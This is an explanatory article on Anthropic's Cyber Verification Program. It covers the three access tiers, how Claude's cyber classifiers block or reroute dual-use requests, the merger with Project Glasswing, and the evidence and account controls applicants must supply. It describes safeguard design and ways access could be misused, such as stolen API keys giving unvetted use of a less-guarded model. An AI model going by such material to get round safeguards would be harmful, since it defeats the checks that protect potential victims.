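# Tiers and vetting in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

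## Why Claude blocks security work and how two access programs became one

The US company Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models, whose public versions block a good deal of cybersecurity work by default. Its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) lifts some of these blocks for security professionals it approves after checking who they are and what work they do. According to the program's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), customers on any paid plan can apply, and everyday secure development doesn't require the program.

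On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the Cyber Verification Program's single level of access with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The program also absorbed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had since April given selected organizations a restricted model, Claude Mythos, to secure critical software. Until then, the models a security team could use depended on which of the two programs accepted it.

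### Work that serves both sides

Anthropic blocks security work because so much of it is dual use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a scanner might report four hundred possible flaws in a bank's payment software. The engineers cannot fix them all this week, and many will turn out to be harmless because nobody outside the bank can reach the faulty code. To rank them, an engineer picks a worrying flaw and tries to write an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw to make the system do something it should not allow, such as showing one customer's records to another. If the exploit works, the flaw goes to the top of the list. But the same exploit could be used to steal records, and a thief who wanted Claude's help writing it would make much the same request as the engineer.

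This is ordinary work for security companies. ArmorCode, for example, joined the CVP under the old rules in August 2026 so that its research and engineering teams could examine exploitability (Lagonsin, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, 2026).

Three kinds of professional work constantly run into the problem. In penetration testing, a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses before someone else does. A red team also attacks with permission, but it imitates a real attacker from start to finish and tests the organization's alarms and staff as well as its software, so the client learns whether anyone would notice an intruder, and how soon. Incident response begins after a real attacker has got in, when responders investigate the intrusion, contain it and repair the damage. This work is defensive, but responders often have to take apart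 the malicious program the intruder left behind, and a request to explain exactly how ransomware spreads could also come from someone who means to copy it.

A security tester differs from an attacker mostly in having permission, and a prompt is poor evidence of permission because anyone can type that they own the server. A developer that judges only the text of a request must therefore either help some criminals or turn away many defenders. Verification adds facts from outside the conversation about who is asking, which employer they work for, and what authority they have over the systems in question.

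### How a request gets stopped

Anthropic's cyber safeguards run automatically while a user works. They use classifiers, which are models that detect certain kinds of requests and responses and flag or block them.

What happens to a flagged request depends on the model. On Opus and Sonnet, two of Anthropic's general-purpose lines, the safeguards block it. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, at launch passed certain cyber requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, so a malicious user would get a reply without the benefit of the stronger model's skill. Fable 5 also passed Opus 4.8 attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and some biology and chemistry requests.

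In its October announcement, Anthropic described the safeguards on its public models as conservative and said that they block most cyber work. The October 2026 version of the help page listed tasks the public models still do, including secure code review, threat modeling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), patching known issues, finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, and triaging security alerts (sorting out which ones matter). It gave malware analysis and exploit validation as examples of work that the classifiers may interrupt. The December version lists only reviewing code, patching known issues, and triaging alerts as permitted work.

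Under the October list, an engineer in the bank example can use a public model to look for flaws in the bank's own code and get help repairing them, but the classifiers may block an attempt to prove that a flaw is exploitable. A team with ten flaws can fix them all without that proof, while a team with thousands would use it to decide where to start.

Anthropic has changed what it blocks at least once. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards are meant to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as in Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1, like Claude Opus 5, lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifiers also sometimes stop harmless work. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce these false positives, and as of December it warns that even approved members may be blocked on tasks their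 tier allows.

### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos through the CVP or a sister program for the life sciences.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart, to selected organizations in April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. By the start of September, Fable 5.1 was open to all and Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November 9. As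 of December, every tier of the CVP includes Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Fable is not included, but members have little use for it because they have Mythos, its less guarded counterpart.

Mythos models still have safeguards. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described the model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted "in some areas", and in the CVP, how far they are lifted depends on the member's tier. Members with Defense Access and members with Specialized Access can both use Mythos 5.2, but they have different requests blocked. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards are the same in every tier.

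Mythos is not the only model that needs them. Anthropic's September system card reported that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by a wide margin on almost all of the cyber evaluations it covered. Anthropic's October help page then called Opus 5.5, a public model, the company's "most capable cyber model yet". Anthropic had separated its two access programs by model line, with Mythos in one and Opus and Sonnet in the other, but by October that division no longer matched how dangerous each model could be.

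### Project Glasswing

Both programs trace back to *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic announced on April 7. Anthropic said then that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine.

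Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so it gave defenders a head start. Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source code, for tasks that included penetration testing and testing compiled programs without seeing the source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs.

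In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic chose organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those that received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Later that month, Mythos 5 began to replace Mythos Preview in the project.

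Even so, Glasswing had only about 200 members, and in the June post Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Verifying flaws is dual-use work, which the public models tend to block, so as the project found more flaws, more people outside it had reason to want access.

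Anthropic could not simply release Mythos to them. On June 2 it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5. That release is easier to reconcile with the June 2 statement given that Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards gave up precision for strength by blocking dual-use cyber work across the board, and much of the burden fell on defenders.

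### The original Cyber Verification Program

In its April announcement, Anthropic said it would first try new cyber safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. In a footnote, it promised a Cyber Verification Program (CVP), to which security professionals could apply if the safeguards hindered their legitimate work. The safeguards and the program both launched on April 16 with Claude Opus 4.7 (Security Boulevard, 2026).

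*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an Anthropic help page in force in July 2026, described two categories of activity that Claude blocked by default. The first was prohibited use, which is almost always malicious and has little or no defensive purpose. Anthropic's examples were writing ransomware and mass data exfiltration (copying data in bulk out of a victim's systems). The second was high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive security tools, which has legitimate defensive applications. Approval through the program lifted the blocks on high-risk dual use only, so approved members still could not use Claude to write ransomware.

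Applying was free, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. The program required data retention, meaning that Anthropic stored prompts and outputs to detect and review misuse. A customer whose contract ruled out storage could set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Approval applied only to one organization's account, so it did not cover a member's private workspace, for example. The program did not cover Claude on the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, but customers of Microsoft's Foundry could apply. Anthropic conceded that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form.

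Two limits mattered more than these. First, the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which before October meant Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5. A hospital's security team could be approved and still be unable to use Mythos unless the hospital was also in Glasswing. Second, the program had only one level of access. A company that wanted to confirm which of its own flaws were real asked for the same permission as a firm that writes attack tools, although a mistake about the firm could do far more harm. Anthropic had to be equally generous or cautious with both.

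### From the August plan to the October merger

On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out a plan to widen access. It argued that the risk is greatest when users can prompt the model directly and try to steer it toward harm, and much lower when they receive only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic therefore used Mythos 5 in Claude Security, its tool for scanning a customer's code, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Customers of those tools would get the results without being able to prompt Mythos for an exploit.

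That arrangement doesn't help penetration testers, who have to work with the model directly. Anthropic planned to expand the CVP for such users, and because direct access is riskier, the program would have to rely more on vetting. Members would first get broader dual-use capabilities on Opus and Sonnet, then Mythos-class access for defensive tasks such as triaging and validating vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, Glasswing would keep growing, in collaboration with the US government, for organizations that protect critically important infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. The August post did not mention a merger.

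Six and a half weeks later, Anthropic opened the October program, which combined the two older programs and offered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in every tier, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Glasswing's partners, who had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, were to move to Specialized Access, the top tier.

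Existing members of both programs did not need to apply again. In the October help page, Anthropic told them that they could keep using their current models under the same terms and security requirements, and that it would move them to "the relevant new program tier" for the three new models. That tier was Specialized Access for Glasswing members, but Anthropic named no single tier for members of the original CVP, which makes sense given that the old program had put very different kinds of work under one approval. Some members were left with two sets of rules, so a team that had joined in the spring could keep using Opus 4.8 on its old terms while a tier governed its use of Opus 5.5.

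The tiers divide high-risk dual use, which the original program treated as a single category. The bank engineer who wants to prove that a flaw is real now needs only Defense Access, while a team whose main work is developing exploits needs Red Team Access. Some activities, such as extortion, remain forbidden in every tier. The table is based on the December 2026 version of Anthropic's help page.

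| Tier | Kind of work allowed | May individuals apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Running day-to-day security, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect intruders, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | No |
| Specialized Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe attack techniques | No |

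## Defense Access: incident responders, infrastructure operators and individual researchers

Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers, covers defensive work from watching for intruders to validating vulnerabilities. A hospital responding to a single break-in may need to do all of this work.

### From the first alert to the patch

Security operations is the daily work of collecting records from an organization's computers, watching for alerts and deciding which deserve attention. In a hospital, an alert might come when a billing clerk opens an email attachment and the clerk's computer starts contacting an unfamiliar server a few minutes later. Public Claude models still help sort alerts, but the records of a real attack can contain the attacker's own commands. Van de Meer (2026) explains in a German-language blog post, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, that the classifiers check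 everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. An analyst who pastes in a log and asks an innocent question about it can therefore trigger them. When that happened to van de Meer in September, Opus 5.5 broke off its answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over.

The hospital's incident responders then have to find out how far the intruder got. They might ask Claude how someone could use a password stolen from the clerk's computer to get into the patient database, and which other machines it would give access to. An intruder halfway through the attack would want to know the same things.

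Meanwhile, a malware analyst examines the attachment to learn what it does and how it avoids detection, so that the hospital can find other copies. A public model may block this work because the same explanation would help someone write similar malware.

Detection engineers write rules that raise an alarm when a known attack pattern appears. To test a rule, an engineer needs something that should trigger it, so she might ask Claude to imitate the attack's behavior or to list variations that the rule would miss. A malware author could use the same list to avoid the alarm.

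Finally, the hospital learns that the attachment exploited a flaw in its document software, and a scan finds dozens more flaws in other programs. The security team then has to triage and validate them, which often requires at least a basic exploit, as in the bank example above.

Anthropic's December help page puts exploit development in Red Team Access but doesn't define the boundary between validation and exploit development. Crashing a test copy of the document software to show that the flaw is real looks like validation, and building a reliable tool for taking over any computer that runs it looks like exploit development, but much ordinary work falls between the two. Members can't find the boundary by trying a request, because a block may be a false positive.

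### Who qualifies

Organizations can apply for their security teams and other employees who regularly do security work. The tier is also meant for critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers. According to Blanco (2026), whose *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* summarized the October announcement, small firms and infrastructure operators of any size qualify. The December help page sets no minimum size.

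In October, Anthropic announced Defense Access for researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The December rules list individual researchers without requiring such a record. They mention bug bounty profiles, which show what a researcher has found, only as evidence that speeds up a review. Even in October, Anthropic's help page did not include a record in its list of things to prepare, so the announcement may have been describing the typical member rather than setting a firm condition. Newcomers can now apply without a record, although a good one presumably still helps.

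Specialized Access concerns power grids and flight systems, but most infrastructure operators do not belong in it, because the tier depends on what a team does with Claude rather than on what its employer runs. An electricity company's security staff mostly investigate alerts and fix flaws, which Defense Access covers. To get Specialized Access, the company would have to show that it is authorized to attack systems such as power grids in tests and explain which of its tasks Red Team Access would not allow. It would also have to accept a limit of 25 users and much stricter security requirements, and a purely defensive team would gain little from the tier.

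### Plans and numbers of users

Defense Access is available on every paid Claude plan: Pro, Max and Ultra for individuals, and Team and Enterprise for organizations. It is also available through the API, which lets customers' own programs send requests to Claude, and through most large cloud services. The main exception is Amazon Bedrock, where for now only organizations with an exemption from data retention can join.

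Defense Access has no default limit on the number of people per organization, whereas Red Team Access allows up to 75. An individual's approval covers only that person. On a Team plan, everyone gets access. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator chooses which roles get it. API customers give it to chosen workspaces, which are separate areas within an organization's account.

Anthropic advises organizations with more than one tier not to give access to employees who do no security work, but a company on a Team plan cannot exclude anyone. If a software firm with twenty employees joins on a Team plan, even its bookkeeper gets a version of Claude with fewer cyber blocks. To limit access to its three security engineers, the firm would need an Enterprise plan or an API account.

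### Account security and the December 15 change

Vetting a member is of little use if a criminal later gets into the member's account, so organizations applying for Defense Access must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account it belongs to.

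Both controls have known weaknesses. A criminal can set up a fake login page, wait for an employee to type in a password and a code, and pass them on to the real site before the code expires. A stolen API key is even easier to use, because anyone who has it can send requests from anywhere. Someone who stole a member's key would get Mythos with reduced safeguards without going through Anthropic's vetting.

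On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will tighten both requirements. Defense Access will then require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, meaning a login method that doesn't work on a fake site. The usual ones are passkeys, which are stored on a phone or computer, and small physical security keys that plug into it. Each holds a secret that works only with the real site's address, so a copy of the site at another address gets nothing it can use. Account recovery matters too, because an attacker who has taken over someone's email or phone number could get in through a recovery message. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting, for example, requires passkeys or security keys and turns off recovery by email and text message.

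The same deadline ends the use of API keys. One passage of the December help page says the tier will no longer allow "static or long-lived" keys, while the instructions for administrators say it will allow no API keys. Members would be wise to plan for the stricter reading. Anthropic recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation now.

### How Workload Identity Federation works

Workload Identity Federation lets a program prove its identity each time it needs access, so nobody has to store a key for it. Anthropic made it available to all its API customers in June 2026, according to the company's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). It relies on an identity provider, such as Google Cloud, Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, that the organization already uses to verify its programs or staff.

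Take a program that a water utility runs on Google Cloud every night to have Claude sort the day's security alerts. As Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains, an administrator first sets up three things. The administrator registers Google Cloud as an identity provider that the utility trusts, creates a "service account" (a named identity for the program, with no password), and writes a rule saying which program may act as that service account. Each night, the following then happens:

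1. The program gets an identity token from Google Cloud. This is a short statement of which program it is, with Google's digital signature.
2. The program sends the token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against Google's published keys and checks that the details in the token fit the rule.
4. If they do, Anthropic sends back an access token, which the program attaches to its requests to Claude.
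5. Two minutes before the access token expires, Anthropic's software starts trying to get a new one, which by default takes a fresh identity token.

The rule sets how long an access token lasts, from one minute to 24 hours. The default is an hour, though the guided setup suggests ten minutes. An access token also can't last more than twice the identity token's remaining lifetime, though this limit is never less than one minute. If the utility's rule allows an hour but the identity token expires in four minutes, the access token lasts eight minutes.

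Federation mainly prevents the theft of stored keys by removing the need to store them. Programmers leave API keys in source code, settings files and build systems, where a thief can find them months later. A thief who copies an access token from a log can use it for at most an hour under the default setting, compared with up to 168 hours for a seven-day key. Stealing the identity token usually doesn't help, because by default Anthropic accepts each one only once if it has a unique serial number. Each program can also have its own service account, so the audit log shows which one caused a problem.

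Federation does not stop an intruder who controls the machine where the program runs, since the intruder can request tokens just as the program does. Anthropic also warns that the method is only as secure as the identity provider. Someone who broke into the utility's Google Cloud account could start a program that matches the rule and get a valid token.

If Anthropic's software finds both an API key and a federation setup, it uses the key, so a team can set up federation correctly and keep using the old key without noticing. To switch over, the team has to remove the key from every place where its programs look for it, check that the programs now use federation, and then delete the key.

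### A municipal water utility

Imagine that the utility serves a town of 40,000 people and has two security staff. It uses the API, and one of the two, who administers the utility's account, applies for the whole organization with a work email address. The application has to include:

- the utility's legal name, address and business registration number
- the administrator's own identity details, including a government photo ID
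- a description of the security work and how the team will use Claude
- the attestation about multi-factor authentication and API keys
- acceptance of the program's terms

A utility applying for Defense Access doesn't have to show the professional certificates or past test reports that Anthropic asks for in Red Team Access. Since the rules change on December 15, the utility would save work by moving to passkeys and federation before applying.

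Approval has no effect for an API customer until the administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the two security staff and turns on Defense Access for it. The default workspace can't be used for this. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* says the account's settings show any requirement the workspace doesn't meet and how to fix it. The service account for the nightly alert sorter also has to be a member of the workspace. Otherwise the two staff would have reduced safeguards, but the alert sorter could not use the workspace.

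The team can then use Claude to investigate a suspicious login to the computer that controls the pumps, reverse-engineer a file found there, and write a rule to detect that file elsewhere. It can also check whether a newly announced flaw in its remote-access software affects the plant's setup. It can't use Claude to stage a full attack on the plant as a test. If the town hires a testing firm for that, the firm has to apply for Red Team Access itself. No tier allows anyone to use Claude to cause physical damage.

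Some utilities have no security staff who could apply to the program. Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reported that an initiative called DEF CON Franklin was seeking donations in August 2026 to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. To use the program for a utility, one of those companies would need to join it and get Anthropic's separate approval for customer work.

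### A lone bug bounty hunter

Many companies offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws in their products and report them privately. For example, a bounty hunter who works alone and pays for a Max plan might suspect that a shopping site's password reset lets her take over other customers' accounts. The site's bounty rules allow her to test this on accounts she created herself.

An independent bug bounty hunter applies as an individual. She needs her passport or another physical photo ID, a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie, and a description of her work. She may add a link to her public bug bounty profile. Anthropic wants the name on any evidence to match the person it is verifying, so a hunter who publishes under a nickname may have to connect it to her legal name first.

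The help page addresses the attestation to organizations, but it doesn't exempt individuals from the December 15 change, so an individual researcher should set up a passkey. If she uses Claude only by signing in, she has no API key to replace.

Her access turns on automatically after approval. She can spend up to half of her weekly usage on Mythos and Fable models combined. On the cheaper Pro plan, she would have to buy credits to use Mythos. Individuals who joined before the tiers existed described a quick process. The researcher behind the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon, and van de Meer also applied on the day of the block.

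The site's code belongs to someone else, but Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use as long as the hunter follows the bounty program's rules. She can ask Claude to help her study how the site creates its reset links, confirm the flaw with two of her own accounts and write the report. If the shop then hired her to look for more flaws, she would need separate approval for client work.

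Defense Access suits an individual bug bounty hunter less well than an infrastructure operator. Bounty hunters look for flaws by attacking live systems with permission, which is close to penetration testing, and Anthropic reserves penetration testing for Red Team Access. Some bounty programs also pay more for a working exploit than for a description of the flaw. If the classifiers block this work, a researcher cannot move up a tier on her own, because Red Team Access accepts only organizations.

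## Red Team Access: organizations that attack systems with permission

Red Team Access is for penetration testing firms and in-house red teams whose main job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. If the bug bounty hunter worked for a testing firm, the firm could apply. Reuters described the tier in Claims Journal as adding offensive work to what Defense Access covers, so a red team that also analyzes malware presumably doesn't need a second tier.

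### What the tier adds

Besides authorized penetration testing and red teaming, Anthropic's December help page lists adversary emulation, offensive tool development and exploit development.

Adversary emulation is red teaming that copies one particular attacker. Suppose a criminal group usually gets into banks by emailing staff a fake invoice, stealing a password saved in the browser and using it to reach the payment servers. A red team emulating the group follows the same steps with similar tools, and the bank learns whether its alarms would catch that group. Criminals could use the plan for such a test to rob the bank.

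Offensive tools are the programs testers use to attack systems. One might give a tester remote control of a computer while hiding from its antivirus software. Testers often write their own tools because security products recognize the well-known ones. A tool that avoids detection during a test would also avoid it if a criminal used it.

Exploit development goes further than the validation allowed in Defense Access. If a malformed file crashes a document server, an exploit developer works out where the file's bytes end up in the server's memory. She then gets around the operating system's protections, arranges the bytes so that the server runs her commands, and refines the method until it works reliably. Someone with none of her skill could run the resulting program against any unpatched copy of the server, which is a good reason to vet exploit developers more strictly than people who only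 confirm flaws.

Even with the target's permission, no tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, or denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline. A team emulating a ransomware gang could use Claude to break in and move through the network, but not to destroy the files at the end. Some firms flood a client's website with traffic, at the client's request, to test whether it stays up, but they can't use Claude for this.

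### Why individuals can't apply, and the limit of 75 users

Anthropic doesn't explain why only organizations can apply, but the reason may be that its requirements depend on people checking each other. It asks for background checks on staff and asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. A person working alone would be running her own background check and approving her own tests. An organization also has colleagues who might notice misuse, and it could lose business if Anthropic removes it from the program.

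Despite this rule, a freelancer can register a company and apply as a business, and one of the routes described below has no minimum number of staff. She would have to use the API or an Enterprise plan, because the tier isn't available on the Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plans.

An approved organization can give access to up to 75 people, all of whom must belong to the team named in its application. For API customers, every account administrator also takes up a seat, even those who never test anything. If the organization exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose program access until it is back under the limit. For example, a firm with 70 testers and four administrators has one seat left. If it adds two more administrators, all 70 testers lose access, possibly during a job.

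The 75-seat limit matters little to most in-house teams, but the largest consultancies employ hundreds of testers. A company with several Claude accounts must apply for each one, and Anthropic doesn't say whether each would get its own 75 seats.

### The four evidence routes

At the October launch, Anthropic used its help page to ask applicants for details of their organization, a description of its work and an attestation about security controls. On the December page, it also asks Red Team applicants for evidence, which varies by type of organization. Having the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

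An in-house red team first has to show that its employer takes security seriously. It can do so with any one of these:

- the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report
- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate
- a SOC 2 Type II report
- a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks that the company identifies its risks, assigns people to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate may cover only one department or product. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, while a Type I report covers only a single date. Both the certificate and the report are evidence that an organization is orderly, but they don't show that anyone there can carry out a penetration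 test.

For that reason the team also needs evidence of its own work. It can offer members' professional certifications, public research or conference talks, or an internal test report with sensitive parts blacked out. The best-known certification is probably OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional). Its exam gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another day to write a report explaining how they did it. Passing is good evidence of practical skill, but it doesn't show how the holder will use that skill.

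Finally, the in-house team names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Operators of critical infrastructure also supply their listing in a sector registry and can use a sector-specific security obligation in place of the annual report or certificates.

A cybersecurity or penetration testing firm needs only one proof, but it must be in the firm's own name. Two of the options involve CVE, the public catalog that gives each known software flaw a number. One is status as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization that the catalog's operators allow to assign those numbers, often for flaws in its own products. This status shows that the firm has a working process for receiving and publishing reports of flaws. The other is a recent CVE credit, a catalog entry that names the firm as the finder, which is evidence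 that the firm found a real flaw and that somebody disclosed it.

Another accepted proof is full membership in FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association whose members help each other during attacks. Existing members must sponsor each new one, so membership shows that other security teams will vouch for the firm. However, the work FIRST members share is mostly defensive, and a good incident response team may have little experience attacking systems.

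Testing accreditations come closest to red team work. CREST, an international nonprofit, reviews how a testing company handles its work, its staff and its clients' data. It also examines individuals, and its Registered Tester certificate is among those an in-house team can use. CHECK is a British government scheme that approves companies to test public-sector systems. Anthropic's example for US firms is FedRAMP 3PAO status, which allows a company to assess cloud services for federal agencies. These are only examples, so newer schemes may count too. One possibility is the Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre launched in November (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience*).

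A smaller testing firm without any of these proofs must instead have a business registration that is at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the last 12 months.

The fourth route is for government red teams, such as the one at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes that team's simulated attacks on two organizations. A government team supplies the same things as an in-house team, except proof of a security program. It may face more doubt, however, because Anthropic said in October that it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, given the risk that they would pass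 on the capabilities or use them for other purposes. The same caution would apply to a private company that develops exploits for a spy agency.

### The required security controls

Every Red Team applicant must also attest to six security controls: phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, limits on API keys, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks. Defense Access won't require the first of these until December 15.

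Company-domain accounts are logins tied to the organization's email addresses. When a tester resigns, the firm closes her address, and she can no longer use it to sign in or recover the account. With a personal address, she could keep access for months if the firm forgot to remove her.

Controlled devices guard against malware on a tester's computer. A passkey protects the login, but the browser then stores a file that keeps the user signed in, and malware can copy that file. If a tester works on the family laptop and his son installs a game that contains malware, a thief could take over the session without the passkey. A firm that controls its computers can restrict what people install, keep software patched and erase a lost machine. Anthropic requires managed devices with malware protection only in Specialized Access, so a Red Team member could meet the controlled-device requirement with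 looser controls.

Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a computer can connect to. They make it harder for an intruder or a dishonest tester to send a finished exploit out of the network. They can also limit the damage from mistakes. If Claude runs commands during a test and gets one digit of an address wrong, the attack could hit a stranger's server unless the network allows connections only to the systems the client agreed to. But testers often need to reach many systems, and the help page sets no minimum for these controls, so a firm could attest to having them while allowing connections to most of the internet.

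Background checks address the risk from insiders. A tester with Red Team Access has a tool for building working exploits and a legitimate reason to use it, so neither a passkey nor a locked-down laptop would stop her from stealing the results. A check might reveal a conviction for fraud or a false work history. It won't identify someone who has never been caught or who turns to crime after being hired. Anthropic doesn't specify what the check must cover or how often a firm must repeat it.

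### Replacing API keys or turning them off

The December page has contradictory requirements for API keys. Its preparation list includes an attestation that Red Team applicants replace their keys at least every seven days, but its setup instructions require administrators to turn API keys off for Red Team Access.

The stricter instruction probably applies in practice, because it describes what the account settings check before they activate a workspace, and a workspace that fails stays inactive. Anthropic's October help page also supports this reading. It gave only Defense Access until December 15 to stop using API keys, which would make little sense if the higher tiers could keep them. The two statements could both be true if the seven-day rule covers keys elsewhere in the organization's account and the workspace with Red Team Access has none.

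Anthropic also has a separate article on the program's security requirements. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites it for the December 15 change to logins and API keys. On the main help page, that change applies to Defense Access, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction for red teams. An applicant would do best to set up Workload Identity Federation before its access starts and assume that no API key will work.

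### A bank's in-house red team

Suppose a regional bank wants its eight testers to emulate the criminal group with the fake invoices. The bank's shares trade on a US exchange, so its annual report already has a section on cybersecurity. Three of the testers hold the OSCP certificate. The application names the team and its leader, gives the headcount, and includes the bank's entry in its regulator's register, since banks generally count as critical infrastructure.

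The confirmation about authorization requires more thought because the bank's systems connect to those of another company, which processes its card payments. The bank's head of security can approve an attack on the bank's own servers but not on the processor's, so the test has to stop at the connection between the two unless the processor also agrees.

The bank probably has most of the security controls already. If its API account has five administrators who aren't testers, they and the eight testers use 13 of the 75 seats. The bank should put the testers in their own workspace and give its other security staff Defense Access, as Anthropic recommends.

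### A three-person firm founded eight months ago

Suppose three testers left a large consultancy and registered their own firm eight months ago. Two of them have the OSCP certificate, their website describes their services, and they have a redacted report from a test they did in the summer. They meet three of the four requirements for a smaller firm but fail the other because the firm has been registered for less than a year, and their experience at the consultancy doesn't make up for that.

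The firm could wait four months, or it could apply as a testing firm with one of the standard proofs, since that route has no minimum age or size. CREST accreditation would qualify, but it takes money and a lot of paperwork. FIRST membership would require sponsors, and CHECK is of little use to a firm that doesn't test British public-sector systems. The firm could also become a CVE Numbering Authority if it regularly published flaws, but that would be a lot of work for three people who mainly want to test clients' networks.

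The quickest option is probably a CVE credit. The founders would look for a flaw in a program they are allowed to test, report it to the developer and ask for the CVE entry to name their firm. Even that could take months, because developers often want to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. Flaws they found at the consultancy won't help if the entries credit their old employer or them personally. Anthropic doesn't define how recent the credit or how serious the flaw must be.

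While Anthropic reviews the rest of the application, it grants the firm Defense Access, a lower tier, if the firm qualifies. If Anthropic turns the firm down for Red Team Access, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Approval would cover only the firm's own systems at first, since client work needs a separate approval.

### Which proofs Anthropic can check

Anthropic advises applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The evidence varies a good deal in how well it meets that standard.

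| Evidence | How Anthropic could check it |
|---|---|
| CVE Numbering Authority status or CVE credit | In the public CVE catalog and its list of partners |
| FIRST membership | In FIRST's public list of members |
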